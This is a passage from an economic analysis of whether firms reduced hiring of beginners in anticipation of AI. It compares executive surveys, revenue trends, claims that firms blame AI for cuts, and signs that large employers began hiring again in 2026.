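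The survey supports anticipation more than waiting, because managers gave a direction and not a range. But a manager who thinks AI will probably take over a junior's work and a manager who has no idea but wants to be careful could both tick "slightly decrease". The survey was also taken in the summer of 2026, when two-thirds of the respondents used AI several times a week or more, so it can't establish what managers believed in early 2023, when hiring in exposed US industries dropped.

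### Falling revenue and the blame on AI

Rost and Stephany also compared these expectations with the firms' revenue. They grouped firms whose revenue had fallen in the latest quarter and was likely to fall again in the next, and did the same for growing firms.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring beginners | Revenue falling | Revenue growing | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hires | 42% | 40% | 29% |
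| More hires | – | 11% | 5% |
| Number of firms | 129 | 150 | 948 |

*Rounded. The 40% is the remainder after the published shares for "no effect" and "more hires".*

Managers of shrinking firms were considerably more likely to expect AI to reduce their hiring, and almost three times as likely as managers in the last column to expect a substantial reduction (15.5% against 5.6%). The question was specifically about AI, so one might expect revenue to matter less if managers could separate AI's effect from everything else.

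Employers may be unable or unwilling to identify the real cause, and blame AI for cuts that falling sales would have forced anyway. Or AI's effect on hiring may depend on sales. If a tool lets ten people do the work of eleven, a growing firm can sell the extra output, while a shrinking firm has no use for it and leaves the next vacancy unfilled. AI could also be reducing revenue, for example at a media agency whose clients now use it to write their own advertisements. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

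The 13-point gap between shrinking firms and the firms in the last column can give a rough idea of how many firms might be wrongly blaming AI. If shrinking firms would have answered like the firms in the last column had their revenue held up, and none of the gap is due to AI, then about a third of the shrinking firms that expected AI to cut hiring blamed the wrong cause. But shrinking firms are only about a tenth of the sample, so correcting their answers would lower the overall figure of 31.3% by just 1.4 points. Managers at the other firms could be making the same mistake, since Germany's economy was weak for nearly everyone. Still, 40% of growing firms also expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners, even though their revenue wasn't falling.

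### Cuts made for AI's potential

Several surveys of executives show the same gap between what AI has done and what managers expect it to do. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide in December 2025 for a *Harvard Business Review* article, *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*. In the survey, 21% said their organizations had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% said they had made large cuts as a result of using it. Another 29% said they were hiring fewer people than usual because of what they expected from AI.

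If these answers are accurate, AI most often affects hiring because firms anticipate what it will do. But the answers don't fit the option value of waiting. A firm that is unsure what AI will do has as much reason to put off layoffs as to put off hiring, because it may need the dismissed workers again. Large cuts make sense only if managers feel fairly sure about AI's effects or want to cut staff for some other reason.

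*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, found much smaller effects in a more representative survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three.

If firms made the whole 0.7% cut by hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations, employment in that group would drop by more than a sixth, because the group held only about 4% of jobs in the ADP sample. That drop is close to the 19% shortfall in the payroll records, but the executives were forecasting the next three years, and most of the shortfall had already happened.

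A third survey, of about 750 US chief financial officers and other executives, also found little sign that AI would soon reduce total employment, though larger companies expected some cuts. Salomé Baslandze and colleagues, who published the survey as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in 2026, found that executives perceived larger productivity gains than their firms' figures showed. The gap may exist because revenue takes time to catch up, but it is also a reason to be cautious about managers' accounts of what AI has replaced.

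Evidence that executives are deliberately waiting is harder to find. Roy (2026), in *66% of CEOs are freezing hiring while betting billions on AI*, attributes the freeze to a "wait-and-see approach" to the returns on AI. Of these sources, this article comes closest to describing the option value of waiting, but it is an opinion piece by the head of a software company and doesn't name the survey behind its figures. The 66% also includes chief executives who planned to cut hiring, not just those who planned to freeze it, and some may have been worried about sales rather than AI.

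### Reasons to credit AI, and reasons not to

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argues that firms may credit AI for cuts they make for other reasons. This is tempting because a chief executive who says that AI has made staff more productive sounds like someone with a plan, and doesn't have to admit that sales are weak or that the company hired too many people in 2021.

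This objection is strongest for statements to investors. Neely reports that ServiceNow's finance chief told investors in October that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people". ServiceNow sells AI software to other companies, so the remark also served as an advertisement. Managers have less to gain from such a claim in an anonymous interview or survey, but they may still mistakenly believe it, because few people can say exactly why their company didn't open a job.

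Managers can also underestimate what AI does. In the interviews with Claude's customers, an executive discovered that employees were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend ten hours a week walking their dogs. A paralegal whose AI-drafted letters impressed two partners at the firm refused to share the method with colleagues. If staff hide their use of AI, a department may cope without replacing someone who left, and its manager may attribute this to a slow year rather than to AI.

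An employer's explanation for hiring less is better evidence when it is specific. "AI has made us more efficient" is consistent with almost any cause of reduced hiring. Others can check a company's explanation if it shows how many documents each reviewer handled before and after it introduced a tool, and how many reviewers it then decided not to hire. None of the surveys of executives collected this kind of record.

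### Large employers start hiring again

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some large employers were hiring again, which is what we would expect if firms had deferred hiring because of AI. Firms that were waiting until they knew more about AI should resume hiring once they have learned enough. Firms that expected too much of it, as McKinsey's surveys suggest many did, should resume hiring once they notice that work isn't getting done.

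But nearly every other explanation predicts a recovery too. Interest rates began to fall in 2024, and companies that had over-hired during the pandemic would eventually have run short of staff. In the model by Friebel and colleagues, hiring recovers even after automation.

If hiring recovers, the types of jobs that come back would help distinguish these causes. If firms had been waiting on AI, hiring should recover most in exposed junior jobs that take long training. If lower interest rates caused the recovery, hiring should also rise for experienced workers and at firms with little interest in AI. Managers at firms that had been waiting should also be able to say what they learned about AI that made them willing to hire.

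In the payroll records, employment of beginners in highly exposed jobs was still falling that July, but this doesn't rule out a recovery in hiring. In the earlier example of an occupation with 100 young workers, about 90 remain two years after hiring drops. If employers then raise yearly hires from 24 to 26, the number of young workers still falls that year, because 27 of the 90 leave.
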